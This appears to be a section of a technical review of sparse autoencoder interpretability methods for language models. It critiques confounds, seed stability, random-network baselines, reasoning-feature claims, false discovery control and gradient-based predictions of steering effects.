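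Removing the cues from the text barely changed the AUC, which suggests that the text classifier had other information to use. That information may have nothing to do with completeness. If the low-reward solutions came from harder problems, words such as "matrix" or "triangle" could reveal the topic and therefore the likely reward. Because GRPO produces several solutions to the same problem, a researcher could test this by comparing a good and a bad solution to each problem, which would hold the topic constant.

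The result for structure alone is also very uncertain. If the ±0.20 is the spread between folds, the three cues could be close to useless or better than the full text. With five folds of 400 solutions, chance would produce a spread of only about 0.03, so the test sets may have been much smaller or very different from one another. Nagilla and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation sets are small and that all results come from single runs. Their claim that the three cues recover most of the separation needs a more precise estimate to support it.

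The AUC of 0.60 may underestimate how much length matters. The median good solution has 1,211 words and the median bad one has 453, a large gap for such a low AUC. Perhaps the AUC is low because bad solutions include both very short texts and very long ones that never reach an answer. The logistic regression would miss this pattern, but a non-linear baseline, like those Di Cicco used for prompt length, could detect it.

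### Comparing the features with the text

The text baseline shows that the wording and layout of a solution can predict its label, but not that the SAE features encode wording and layout. The study reports AUCs for the text and silhouettes for the SAE, so the two results aren't on the same scale.

Equal AUCs would not settle the question either. Suppose an SAE feature and a missing box each flag 310 bad solutions and 10 good ones, so both have an AUC of 0.65. If they flag the same solutions, combining them adds nothing. If the feature instead flags 310 of the bad solutions that have a box, and 10 other good ones, the two together flag 620 bad solutions and 20 good ones, and the AUC rises to 0.80. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing can distinguish these cases by comparing a baseline model with a joint one.

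The text baseline should be simple, such as word counts. Llama computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could recover anything the features contain, including the quality of the reasoning. A gain over word counts would show that the features make additional information easy to read out, though that information could still be about the problem's topic or difficulty.

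Alternatively, the researcher could use only solutions that have a box and a closed reasoning block, and test whether the features still separate good from bad. Several hundred bad solutions should meet both conditions.

The two features that Nagilla and colleagues describe don't settle the question. One responds to symbolic mathematics, with tokens such as "matrix", "rows" and "theta". The other responds to words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", and to some common function words. Both could follow the type of problem or the style of the solution. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a theoretical reason to expect features chosen by contrasting two classes to concentrate on such cues. Nagilla and colleagues present the features as illustrations and don't claim that they cause good reasoning.

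### A general-purpose dictionary as a control

The researchers also repeated the analysis with an SAE that was not trained on the reward data. It is one of the 256 SAEs in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which were trained on Llama-3.1-8B using ordinary text.

On the same 2,000 solutions, this SAE's full dictionary had a silhouette of 0.012. No feature exceeded 0.059, so none passed the threshold. The researchers instead took the 50 features that differed most between the classes, projected them with UMAP and got a silhouette of 0.02. This is evidence that UMAP does not create two clusters from every set of selected features. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the 0.79 comes from fitting the SAE to the curated solutions.

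The general-purpose features can still contain information about the classes despite their low silhouette score. Their total strength alone predicted the class with an AUC of 0.61, about as well as length did. A probe trained on the individual features might do far better, but the study doesn't report one for either SAE.

The two SAEs also differ in much more than reward filtering. He et al. trained theirs on web pages, code, books and scientific papers, truncated to 1,024 tokens, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. Many of those features have nothing to do with mathematics; one in a larger dictionary responds only to Brexit. An SAE trained only on worked solutions can devote its features to how solutions differ, whether or not the solutions were filtered by reward.

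Solution length is a less likely explanation. He and colleagues tested their SAEs on 8,192-token documents, and reconstruction error in the last 1,024 tokens was only 12% higher than on the training data.

Nagilla and colleagues acknowledge that their control cannot separate the effect of reward filtering from that of training on the same kind of text. They propose training an SAE in the same way on unfiltered solutions. Since the filtered set kept both extremes, the unfiltered SAE might separate the classes just as well, which would mean the filtering contributed little. The comparison would need several runs of each SAE, because dictionaries can also differ between random seeds.

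## What the dictionary's own training adds: correlated concepts, random seeds and untrained networks

Nagilla and colleagues could not tell how much of their result came from the language model and how much from the solutions on which they trained the SAE. The same uncertainty affects every dictionary, because what an SAE learns depends on which concepts occur together in its training text, on its random starting weights, and on structure in the text that even an untrained network preserves. Experiments suggest that partly correlated concepts do little harm. Random starting weights matter more, since many features don't reappear when researchers retrain the SAE with new ones. A common test of feature descriptions also gives similar scores for trained and untrained networks.

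### Planted correlations

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds each sentence through random choices. Every sentence has a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The causal model behind the data is a chain:

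concepts → sentence → activation → feature strengths

None of the concepts affects another, so the researchers made two of them correlate by oversampling sentences that were both positive and about science when they trained the feature extractors. They used six levels of correlation, from 0 to 1. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed fixed, so a given sentence had the same activations at every level, and any change in the features came from training the extractor. In the 1,007 test sentences, the concepts were uncorrelated.

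An SAE might merge correlated concepts that the network represents separately, because one merged feature can incur a lower sparsity penalty than two separate ones. Suppose a science sentence has the activation *u*, a positive sentence has *v*, and a sentence that is both has *u* + *v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular and have length 1. To reconstruct the sum, a dictionary with separate features for *u* and *v* uses two strengths of 1, for a penalty of 2λ, while a merged feature in the direction (*u* + *v*)/√2 uses a single strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

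The SAE can lower its penalty by adding the merged feature, but it still needs *u* and *v* for sentences that are only about science or only positive. If the two values always occur together in the training text, the merged feature is enough, and it correlates perfectly with both concepts there. The merger can be detected only in text where the concepts also occur separately. For example, if each value occurs independently in half the sentences, the projection onto the merged direction correlates with each at only 0.71.

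### Results at each level of correlation

The researchers compared linear probes with four kinds of SAE:

- ReLU SAEs are the standard kind, with a sparsity penalty.
- Top-K SAEs keep only the *k* strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero.
- SpADE SAEs make weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the differences between the activations of two sentences.

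The main measure was the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. For each concept value, such as "science", the researchers chose the feature that correlated most strongly with it in the training text. They then measured that feature's correlation on the test sentences and averaged the results. Choosing and scoring features on different sentences avoids double dipping.

Probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of 0.9, where their scores dropped sharply. Scores for probes and SpADE were steady up to 0.5, while those for SSAEs stayed steady even at 1.0. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs were generally the best unsupervised methods. Repeating the experiment with past tense and passive voice gave largely similar results.

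Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves many sentences that separate the concepts. If each value occurred in half the sentences, 5% would have one value without the other, or about 19,000 sentences in a set the size of the original training data (382,459 sentences). Mueller and colleagues conclude that with a good method, researchers may not need to worry about correlated concepts unless the correlation is nearly complete. This is reassuring for most natural text, but not for data like the reasoning benchmarks, where the type of reasoning and the source never varied separately.

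The SSAEs' steady score of 1.0 is harder to interpret. The researchers say that the theory behind SSAEs predicts it, but they also note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without extra assumptions. The MCC also averages over all values of all four concepts, which makes it insensitive to the two values they manipulated. If the correlations for "science" and "positive" both fell by 0.3, the MCC would fall by only about 0.04. The comparison with other SAEs is also confounded, as the researchers acknowledge, because they trained the SSAEs on the last layer and the others on a middle layer.

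SAEs that other groups had trained on large amounts of natural text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences, and recovered the past tense far better. A large, varied training set may therefore be a good substitute for text made to separate particular concepts.

### One concept in many features

To see why the MCC was well below 1, the researchers measured how concepts and features correspond. For each feature, they calculated the share *R*ⱼ of its importance that goes to predicting concept *j*. With four concepts, the feature's disentanglement is

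*D* = 1 + Σ *R*ⱼ log₄ *R*ⱼ

The score is 1 if a feature helps predict only one of the four concepts, 0.5 if it is equally important for only two, and 0 if it is equally important for all four. Completeness is the same calculation for a concept, and is high if a single feature carries most of the information about it.

Disentanglement was high for every kind of SAE (most features tracked one concept), but completeness was low (each concept was spread over many features). For most SAEs, a probe's performance levelled off at about ten features, but for ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50.

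A correlation between one feature and an external variable may therefore understate how well the dictionary as a whole captures that variable, and removing the feature probably won't remove the concept.

### Why separate features have shared effects

High disentanglement suggests that changing a feature should change only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering. They set the best feature for a concept value to five times its highest strength in the training text, then used a probe on the last layer to measure how all the concepts changed. They defined selectivity as

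selectivity = change in the target value / sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts

where every change counts as positive. The table gives the average over features:

| SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

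For a science feature, the other three concepts have seven values in total. A selectivity of 0.29 would mean that, on average, these values changed about half as much as "science" did.

Selectivity didn't consistently fall as the correlation rose, and in four of the six comparisons it was higher at 0.9, so the planted correlation is unlikely to be the main cause of the side effects. It may matter more when it is complete, since the researchers report that steering with SAEs trained at a correlation of 1 tended to change several concepts in the generated text. For example, steering with a science feature from one such SAE made Gemma continue "Once upon a time" with a story about a "brave" girl with a heart condition. With an SAE trained on uncorrelated concepts, the girl had a genetic disorder and wasn't called brave.

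When the researchers steered two features together, the change in a concept was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one separately (*R*² of 0.98 or higher), so the side effects don't come from interactions between features. But effects can be additive without being selective. If one feature raises "science" by 3 and "positive" by 1, and another does the reverse, steering both raises each concept by 4, as addition predicts, even though each feature affects both concepts.

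A more likely explanation is that disentanglement depends on which sentences activate a feature, while steering depends on how the rest of the network responds when the feature's decoder direction is added to the activation. A feature might be active only on science sentences while its decoder direction also points partly towards positive sentiment. Later layers may also have learned that science texts use the passive voice more often, in which case a change in voice would come from that association. Steering at five times the usual maximum may also produce an activation unlike any the network normally processes.

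Earlier work cited in the study had found that the features that best detect a concept are rarely the ones that best control it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the probe, and the effects became larger but slightly less selective. So steering a feature may change much more than the quality people were rating, even if the feature correlates only with that rating.

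### Random seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ because training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a single training run is enough to predict which features will recur with other seeds.

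They trained Top-K SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each value of *k*. To match features, they compared decoder directions by cosine similarity. A feature counted as stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other SAEs, and as unstable if it had one in neither. These are the results for one seed after a billion training tokens:

| *k* | Features active often enough to analyse | Stable features, out of all 8,192 |
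|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

At *k* = 256, most features were never active, and only about 16% of the active ones were stable. The activations have 512 entries, so an SAE that can use 256 features at once has many ways to reconstruct them. This may be why different seeds produced such different dictionaries.

The 64% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which comes from a much larger network. The 64% may also be too high, because all the SAEs received the training text in the same order, which Lim and colleagues acknowledge probably makes features easier to match.

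### Neighbour crowding

Lim and colleagues then predicted stability from six statistics of a single SAE. At *k* = 64, a logistic regression on all six had an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature is active alone. The best single predictor, with an AUC of 0.816, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. These figures exclude features that matched in only one of the other two SAEs, which are probably the hardest to classify.

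Features in crowded regions were more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that every SAE would have to find an isolated direction but could divide a crowded region in many ways. They now suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts to which every SAE devotes features, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights.

Crowding and stability both depend on cosine similarity, so the relation between them could be an artefact. A feature in a crowded region might be matched to a neighbour of its true counterpart. To check this, Lim and colleagues correlated the activation strengths of stable features with those of their matches. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Randomly rotating the other dictionary, which keeps its geometry but destroys real correspondence, reduced the AUC of crowding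 to about 0.50.

The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models almost as well as classifiers trained on those models' own features. On GPT-2 small, its AUC was 0.772 with the statistics rescaled for the new model, but 0.414 without rescaling. Anyone using it to screen features in another model family should therefore test it there first.

### A link to one numbered feature

A paper might report that feature 9,417 in an SAE's dictionary correlates with human ratings. The index has no meaning outside that dictionary, and the feature may not exist in another one. To repeat the test, a researcher has to train new SAEs, find the closest match to the feature in each, and calculate that match's correlation with the ratings.

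The last step is necessary even for a good match. Suppose the original feature correlates with the ratings at 0.50 and with its match at 0.90. The match's correlation with the ratings could then be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. The limits are

0.50 × 0.90 ± √((1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.45 ± 0.38

If the feature doesn't recur, another SAE may have split the same concept differently, so that several features together predict the ratings just as well. The researcher could test this by predicting the ratings from each seed's full dictionary. If the predictions were equally good, the activations would contain information about the ratings, but the claim about one feature would depend on the seed.

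### Dictionaries from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. An earlier version had the title "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

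| Version | Network weights | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised except token vectors | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | Random, but the same each time a token occurs |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original starting weights | Pythia's original starting values |
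| Control | Trained | New random numbers each time a token occurs |

A language model described 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, it then received new examples with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. The AUC of these judgments is the feature's interpretability score.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. SAE reconstruction metrics were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

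The control may score lower than the other random versions because, in those versions, each token keeps the same vector wherever it occurs, so its activations stay recognisable in later layers. One feature from a random network was active on the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A description can predict such a feature well even though the words are unrelated in meaning.

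To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total strength that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an *H* of 0. In the trained networks, *H* rose from layer to layer, while in the random ones it stayed lower. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. For example, one feature from a trained network responded to phrases about economic development.

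Heap and colleagues offer two reasons why an SAE can find sparse features in a random network. First, the input may already be a combination of sparse features *z*, so that *x* = *Dz* plus noise. A layer that multiplies *x* by random weights *W* then produces (*WD*)*z* plus noise, which contains the same features in new directions that an SAE can learn. Second, random networks may make their inputs sparser, as they did in some of the researchers' simulations. The researchers leave open which effect matters more.

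### Objections and earlier results

Some tests have separated trained networks from random ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from chess games when the network was trained. Heap and colleagues reply that language is a special case because many of its concepts correspond to rare words; a knight fork in chess, by contrast, has no token of its own.

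One could also object that an SAE that finds token features in a random network is describing it correctly, because the network passes on the identity of each token. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks. They conclude only that a high average interpretability score is not evidence of learned computation. Researchers continue to compare SAEs with random baselines, for example in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

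### Features of the data and features of the computation

A feature of the data reflects a property of the text that even a random network would pass on, such as which token occurs, whereas a feature of the model's computation exists only because of the weights the network learned in training. The untrained GPT-2 XL predicted brain responses using features of the data, namely word position and word rate.

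Which kind of feature matters depends on the claim. If a feature for the token "papers" correlates with ratings of how academic a text is, that may be a useful finding about the texts, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned what academic writing is. To support that claim, the researcher should train a second SAE on a version of the network with random weights, using the same text and settings, and test how well its features predict the ratings. With these features as set B in the two-set partition, the unique variance of the original features shows what training the network added.

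The choice of random network also affects what the comparison measures. Randomising everything removes all learned information, while keeping the trained token vectors preserves what the network has learned about individual words. In the second case, the comparison shows what the later layers add.

Each problem calls for a different control:

| Control | What the researcher changes | Result that would weaken the claim |
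|---|---|---|
| Repeated seeds | The SAE's starting weights | The link disappears |
| Varied training data | Which concepts occur together in the SAE's training text | The link disappears or moves to another concept |
| Random-network dictionary | The weights of the network itself | The link remains equally strong |

Nagilla and colleagues propose training an SAE on unfiltered solutions, which is an example of varying the training data. To interpret the result, they would have to match the two sets of solutions in number, length and topic.

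These controls change the dictionary but not the texts the researcher uses to measure the link. If longer answers get higher ratings in those texts, a feature can still predict the ratings by tracking length, even if it recurs with every seed and is absent from random networks. Trained networks learn to represent a text's format and style as well as its meaning, so a feature that depends on training may still reflect a confound.

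## Reasoning features: vocabulary and the problem of many candidates

When a language model reasons step by step, its text contains words such as "wait" and "but" far more often than other text does, so a feature that detects these words can look like a feature for reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, first released in January 2026, tested candidate features from six models. In most of its tests, the majority of candidates responded when the researchers inserted a few words into ordinary text. The case against the remaining candidates is weaker. Separately, a search through thousands of features will find some that match any label by chance, and correcting for this does not remove the vocabulary confound.

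### Contrastive feature selection

Researchers usually find reasoning features by running an SAE on text with step-by-step reasoning and on text without it, such as direct answers, then keeping the features whose activation strengths differ most between the two.

The January study took its reasoning text from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems (the s1K dataset) or from a set of general questions answered with explicit reasoning. Its other text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The researchers cut 1,000 texts from each source into passages of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest strength in a passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*:

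*d* = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation within the two groups

The 100 features with the highest *d* became the candidates. Their average *d* was between 0.60 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

Worked mathematics differs from web text in topic and layout as well as vocabulary. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the topic constant by giving DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the same problems with and without reasoning. However, they trained a separate SAE for each mode, so some of the differences they report may come from the SAEs. When they suppressed the three most active features during reasoning, the model's mathematical notation and boxed answers got worse. They conclude that reasoning and formatting are tightly coupled, but the result would look the same if those three features mainly represented formatting.

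Translation changes the vocabulary but keeps much of the layout. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for features that were active in at least four of six languages just before the final answer. The most consistent ones responded to punctuation before the answer, words that introduce it (such as "is" and its translations), and markers of a new step. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, therefore proposes varying repeated words and text structure independently, much as Devbunova crossed context with prompt format.

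### Why an SAE may prefer the word

The January study's theoretical argument starts from the sparsity penalty. If an SAE's directions are perpendicular, a penalty of λ lowers every feature strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. Suppose λ is 1 and an activation has a strength of 2 in the direction for "wait". The rest of the reasoning also has a total length of 2, but it is spread over 100 directions because every argument is different. Each of these directions has a strength of 0.2, since √(100 × 0.2²) = 2. The SAE keeps a strength of 1.5 in the "wait" direction and sets the other 100 strengths to zero.

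This argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a model added the same vector to its activations whenever it reconsidered a step, the SAE would retain that vector as easily as it retains the direction for "wait". The argument is the paper's motivation for its tests, which have to show whether real features behave this way.

### The word-insertion test

For each candidate, the researchers checked whether a few associated words were enough to activate it:

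1. Rank the tokens in the reasoning text by the feature's average strength on them, and do the same for sequences of two and three tokens.
2. Take 500 passages of ordinary text as they are, and 500 with some of the top-ranked tokens or sequences inserted.
3. Try eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or adding them together with the words that usually precede them.
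4. Calculate Cohen's *d* between the altered and unaltered passages, and keep the largest of the eight values.

A feature passed if its *d* was below 0.2 or not statistically significant. The researchers counted a *d* of 0.8 or more as a large response. The ranges in the table cover the layers and datasets tested for each model:

| Model | Candidates that responded | Candidates with a large response | Remaining candidates examined further |
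|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 72–90% | 39–66% | 91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45–83% | 23–54% | 117 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67–83% | 26–37% | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% | 40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43–56% | 1–2% | 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43–46% | 6–8% | 40 |

Keeping the best of eight attempts biases the test towards finding a response, but only slightly. With 500 passages in each group, chance produces a *d* of 0.2 or more in about one attempt in 1,200, so eight attempts would mislabel fewer than 1% of features.

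The threshold matters more, because a feature with a *d* of 0.3 after the insertion counts as responding even if reasoning text raises it by 0.8. In the Gemma-2 models, most of the features that responded did so weakly. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting words raised the average feature strength from 417 to 550, almost as high as the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very strong features probably account for most of the rise in the average, and for a typical candidate the words seem to explain only part of the difference.

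The test also compares altered passages only with unaltered ones. Putting three tokens at the start was the most effective method for 70% of the features at that layer. Out-of-place words at the start of a passage might activate some features whatever the words are. Inserting unrelated words would show how often this happens.

A feature that responds to "wait" may still detect more than the word. Writers often use "wait" when they are about to reconsider something, so a feature that represents reconsidering might respond to it even in a recipe. But the test does show that a large difference in activation between reasoning and ordinary text is poor evidence for a reasoning feature, since a few words can produce much of that difference.

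### The search for counterexamples

The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, to look for counterexamples to the remaining candidates, with at most 20 candidates per model, layer and dataset:

1. Gemini receives the feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages that activate it strongly, and proposes what the feature detects.
2. It writes five passages that fit this description but contain no reasoning. A passage counts as a false positive if the feature reaches more than half of its maximum strength on reasoning text.
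3. It paraphrases five of the reasoning passages, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the feature stays below 5% of that maximum.
4. It repeats these steps until it has three of each kind, or for ten rounds.
5. It decides from all the evidence whether the feature is a genuine reasoning feature.

Gemini classified none of the 365 features in the table as genuine. One feature from Gemma-3-4B was active on a passage that split the multiplication of 63 by 400 into two steps. It was also active on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately." Gemini concluded that the feature detects language about handling things one at a time.

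Some of the published counterexamples are less convincing. One feature was active on division problems and also on "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." The study counts the passage about tires as free of reasoning, but it describes someone working out what to check and in what order, so a planning feature should respond to it. Some paraphrases also changed more than the wording. The one that seems to correspond to 63 times 400 contains no calculation, only general remarks about shortcuts for multiplying large numbers. If a paraphrase removes the reasoning, a reasoning feature should be inactive on it.

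The search is also very strict. It allows up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so a feature that was right 90% of the time would still produce about five errors of each kind. However, three quarters of the searches with a reported length ended within two rounds, so Gemini usually needed at most ten attempts. Running the same search on a feature for something uncontroversial, such as French text, would show whether any feature can pass.

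The researchers limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. A feature may respond partly to words and partly to reasoning, and a model may spread reasoning over many features, none of which would pass the test on its own. The earlier finding that SAEs spread one concept over many features makes the second possibility a serious one.

Other researchers have defended reasoning features by showing that steering with them makes models reason for longer. The January study argues that strengthening a "wait" feature could have the same effect by making the model write "wait" more often. The study also includes a small experiment in which each of three top features of Gemma-3-12B was added at twice its maximum strength. Accuracy on the science questions of GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The lowest figure is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options,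 so this much steering probably disrupted the model's output. The experiment had no random vectors for comparison, so it provides little evidence about whether the features matter for reasoning in particular.

### False discoveries among 16,000 features

Contrastive selection searches a whole dictionary, often of 16,384 features. If none of them were related to the label and a researcher tested each at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 819 would pass by chance.

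Suppose instead that 200 features are related to the label and all 200 pass. About 809 of the other 16,184 will pass too, so 80% of the selected features are false discoveries. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this share:

false discovery rate = average of (false discoveries / all discoveries)

where the average runs over repetitions of the whole study, and the share is zero if nothing is selected.

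The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it can miss many real relations. The January study used it with a threshold of 0.01, so almost none of its candidates differed between the two kinds of text by chance, but most of them still responded to inserted words.

### Model-X knockoffs

Testing features one at a time has another drawback, since a feature can pass just because it correlates with another one that predicts the label. Model-X knockoffs deal with both problems. For every feature, the researcher generates a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, with two properties:

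- Exchanging any features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The copies therefore have the same correlations with the other features as the originals do.
- Given the original features, the copies contain no information about the label.

The researcher then fits one model to the features and the copies together and compares each feature's coefficient with that of its copy:

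*W* = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its copy|

If a feature adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the label, *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with a *W* of −*t* or lower therefore estimates how many useless features have a *W* of *t* or higher. To keep the false discovery rate below *q*, the researcher selects all features with *W* ≥ *t*, using the smallest *t* for which

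(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

For example, if 20 features are above 0.5 and one is below −0.5, the ratio is 2/20, or 0.10.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to sentiment, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-70M. Knockoffs require an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is hard with more features than sentences, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active features. This step didn't use the labels, so it avoids the circular selection described earlier. At a target rate of 0.1, the method selected 129 features with a *W* of at least 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features can have had a *W* of −0.158 or lower.

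Meeting the target of 0.1 depends on the copies being accurate. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are mostly zero and rarely or never negative. One of the top ten features was active in only 5% of cases. A normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero, so a swap with the original would be easy to notice, and the true rate of false discoveries could differ from 10%. Even with perfect copies, 10% is an average over repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false, although Enkhbayar suggests researchers could report that at most 10% are.

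Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, but this doesn't follow. Like unique variance, the method can miss features that predict sentiment well but duplicate each other. Some useful features may also be too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences.

### A confound missing from the model

Knockoffs show whether a feature adds information about the label beyond the other variables in the model. If the confound isn't one of those variables, they offer no protection against it. Suppose a feature is active exactly when an answer contains "wait", and a researcher tests it on equal numbers of step-by-step and direct answers:

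| | Step-by-step answers | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing "wait" | 80% | 10% |
| Answers in which the feature is active | 80% | 10% |
| Answers in which its copy is active | 45% | 45% |

With no other variables in the model, the copy is active as often as the feature overall but has no relation to the type of answer. The feature therefore gets a much larger coefficient than its copy, and the method selects it. This is a correct discovery by the method's own definition, since the feature does predict the label. More data would only make the selection more certain.

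To change the result, the researcher has to include the presence of "wait" as another variable, both when generating the copies and when fitting the model. The feature then adds no information beyond that variable. Length, topic or layout would have to be included in the same way, and the researcher has to think of each one in advance.

Enkhbayar's model contained only the 512 most active features, so a selected feature might predict sentiment only because it correlates with sentence length or with one of the 32,256 features left out. Knockoffs also can't help with the reasoning benchmarks discussed earlier, because the source already determines the label and no feature can add information about it.

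### Discovery scores and the effects of interventions

Researchers often select features to change them, for instance to make a model reason for longer. Guo, Li and Chen asked in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026) whether the scores used to select features predict the effects of changing them. A discovery score here is any number computed from observed activations and outcomes, such as a correlation, Cohen's *d* or a probe coefficient.

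They prove that these scores generally cannot determine the effect of a change. In one of their examples, two entries of the activation are equal on every prompt, and the output depends only on the second. Raising the first entry therefore doesn't change the output, but a regression of the output on that entry has a slope of 1, so it predicts that raising the entry by 1 will raise the output by 1. No score computed from these prompts could show which entry the output depends on, because the two are perfectly collinear.

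The missing information comes from the network itself. A gradient shows how fast the output changes as each entry of the activation changes, and researchers can calculate it for a prompt with one backward pass, the same computation used in training. The predicted effect of an intervention is

predicted effect = average over prompts of (change in the activation × gradient)

where the multiplication is done entry by entry and the results are added up.

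Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with that of a linear probe on eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and simple addition. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test the predictions. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer. The middle column of the table is for steering along features chosen by a discovery method that allows for correlations between features. The last two columns are for ablation, or setting one feature to zero, and show how often each method predicted the direction of the effect:

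| Model | Median size of the gradient's prediction relative to the probe's | Gradient correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, whereas the ablation removed the feature at every token except the first. If a feature was never active on the last token, the probe predicted zero effect. Probes that averaged over tokens avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

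A gradient is nearly guaranteed to agree with the effects of very small steering steps, since it is defined by small changes, so larger steps are a better test. When Guo and colleagues scaled the step to a feature's highest observed strength, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Mueller and colleagues steered at five times the maximum, so gradients might have predicted their results poorly.

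The method also affects which feature a researcher would choose. In 28 comparisons across the four models, the gradient ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times, the discovery method 3 times and the probe once. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that the discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability, but removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

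None of the eleven tasks involves long reasoning, and a large effect on an answer doesn't show that a feature represents reasoning. The gradient could still help separate reasoning from vocabulary, because a researcher can calculate it for different outputs. A feature that strongly affects the probability of "wait" but hardly affects that of a correct final answer is more likely to control wording than reasoning.

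## Human ratings of answers: length as confound or as cause

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's comparisons of answers to the same prompt, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Longer answers tend to win these comparisons, so a feature that correlates with the ratings may only track length. But a feature may also affect the rating partly by changing the answer's length, in which case controlling for length removes part of the effect.

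### Features of pairs of answers

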